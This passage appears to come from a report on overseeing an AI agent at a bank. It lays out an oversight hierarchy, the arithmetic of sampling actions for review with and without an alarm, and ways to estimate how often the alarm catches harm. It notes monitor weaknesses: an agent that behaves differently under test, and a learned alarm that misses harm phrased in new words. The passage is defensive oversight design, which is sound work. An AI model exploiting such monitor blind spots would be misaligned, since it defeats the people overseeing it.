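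Applied to an agent at the bank, an abstraction hierarchy for oversight might look like this:

| Level | Overseeing the agent |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Making harm less likely and less severe; complying with the law |
| Abstract function | Balance of harmful actions stopped, found late and missed; reviewing time against the number of actions |
| Generalised function | Monitoring, intervening, escalating cases, requesting changes to the agent |
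| Physical function | What the logs record; what the alarm detects; how quickly staff can stop the agent |
| Physical form | Logs, alarm software, controls and staff |

The balance in the second row holds by arithmetic because every harmful action belongs to one of the three groups. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and an overseer has time to review 200. If she picks them at random, she will see about one harmful action every five days. Now suppose an alarm flags 500 actions, including eight of the harmful ones. If she reviews 200 of those at random, she will see about three harmful actions a day. If she had time to review all 500, she would see all eight, but she could not find the other two by reviewing only flagged actions.

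This calculation holds whether the agent is writing letters or checking accounts, so the bank can keep using the same model of oversight when the agent's work or version changes. It has to measure the numbers again each time, and two of them, the number of harmful actions and the share that the alarm catches, are hard to measure because some harmful actions go unnoticed. The bank could estimate the share that the alarm catches by planting known harmful actions in a test environment, provided the agent and the alarm behave there as they do in real use.

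The overseer still needs the model of lending, because she can't recognise an unfair refusal without knowing what fair lending requires. She also needs real authority and enough time. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. If the alarm is itself a learned model, its link to "monitoring" is another hypothesis. An alarm trained on past incidents might respond to their wording and fail to go off when an agent does the same harm in different words.
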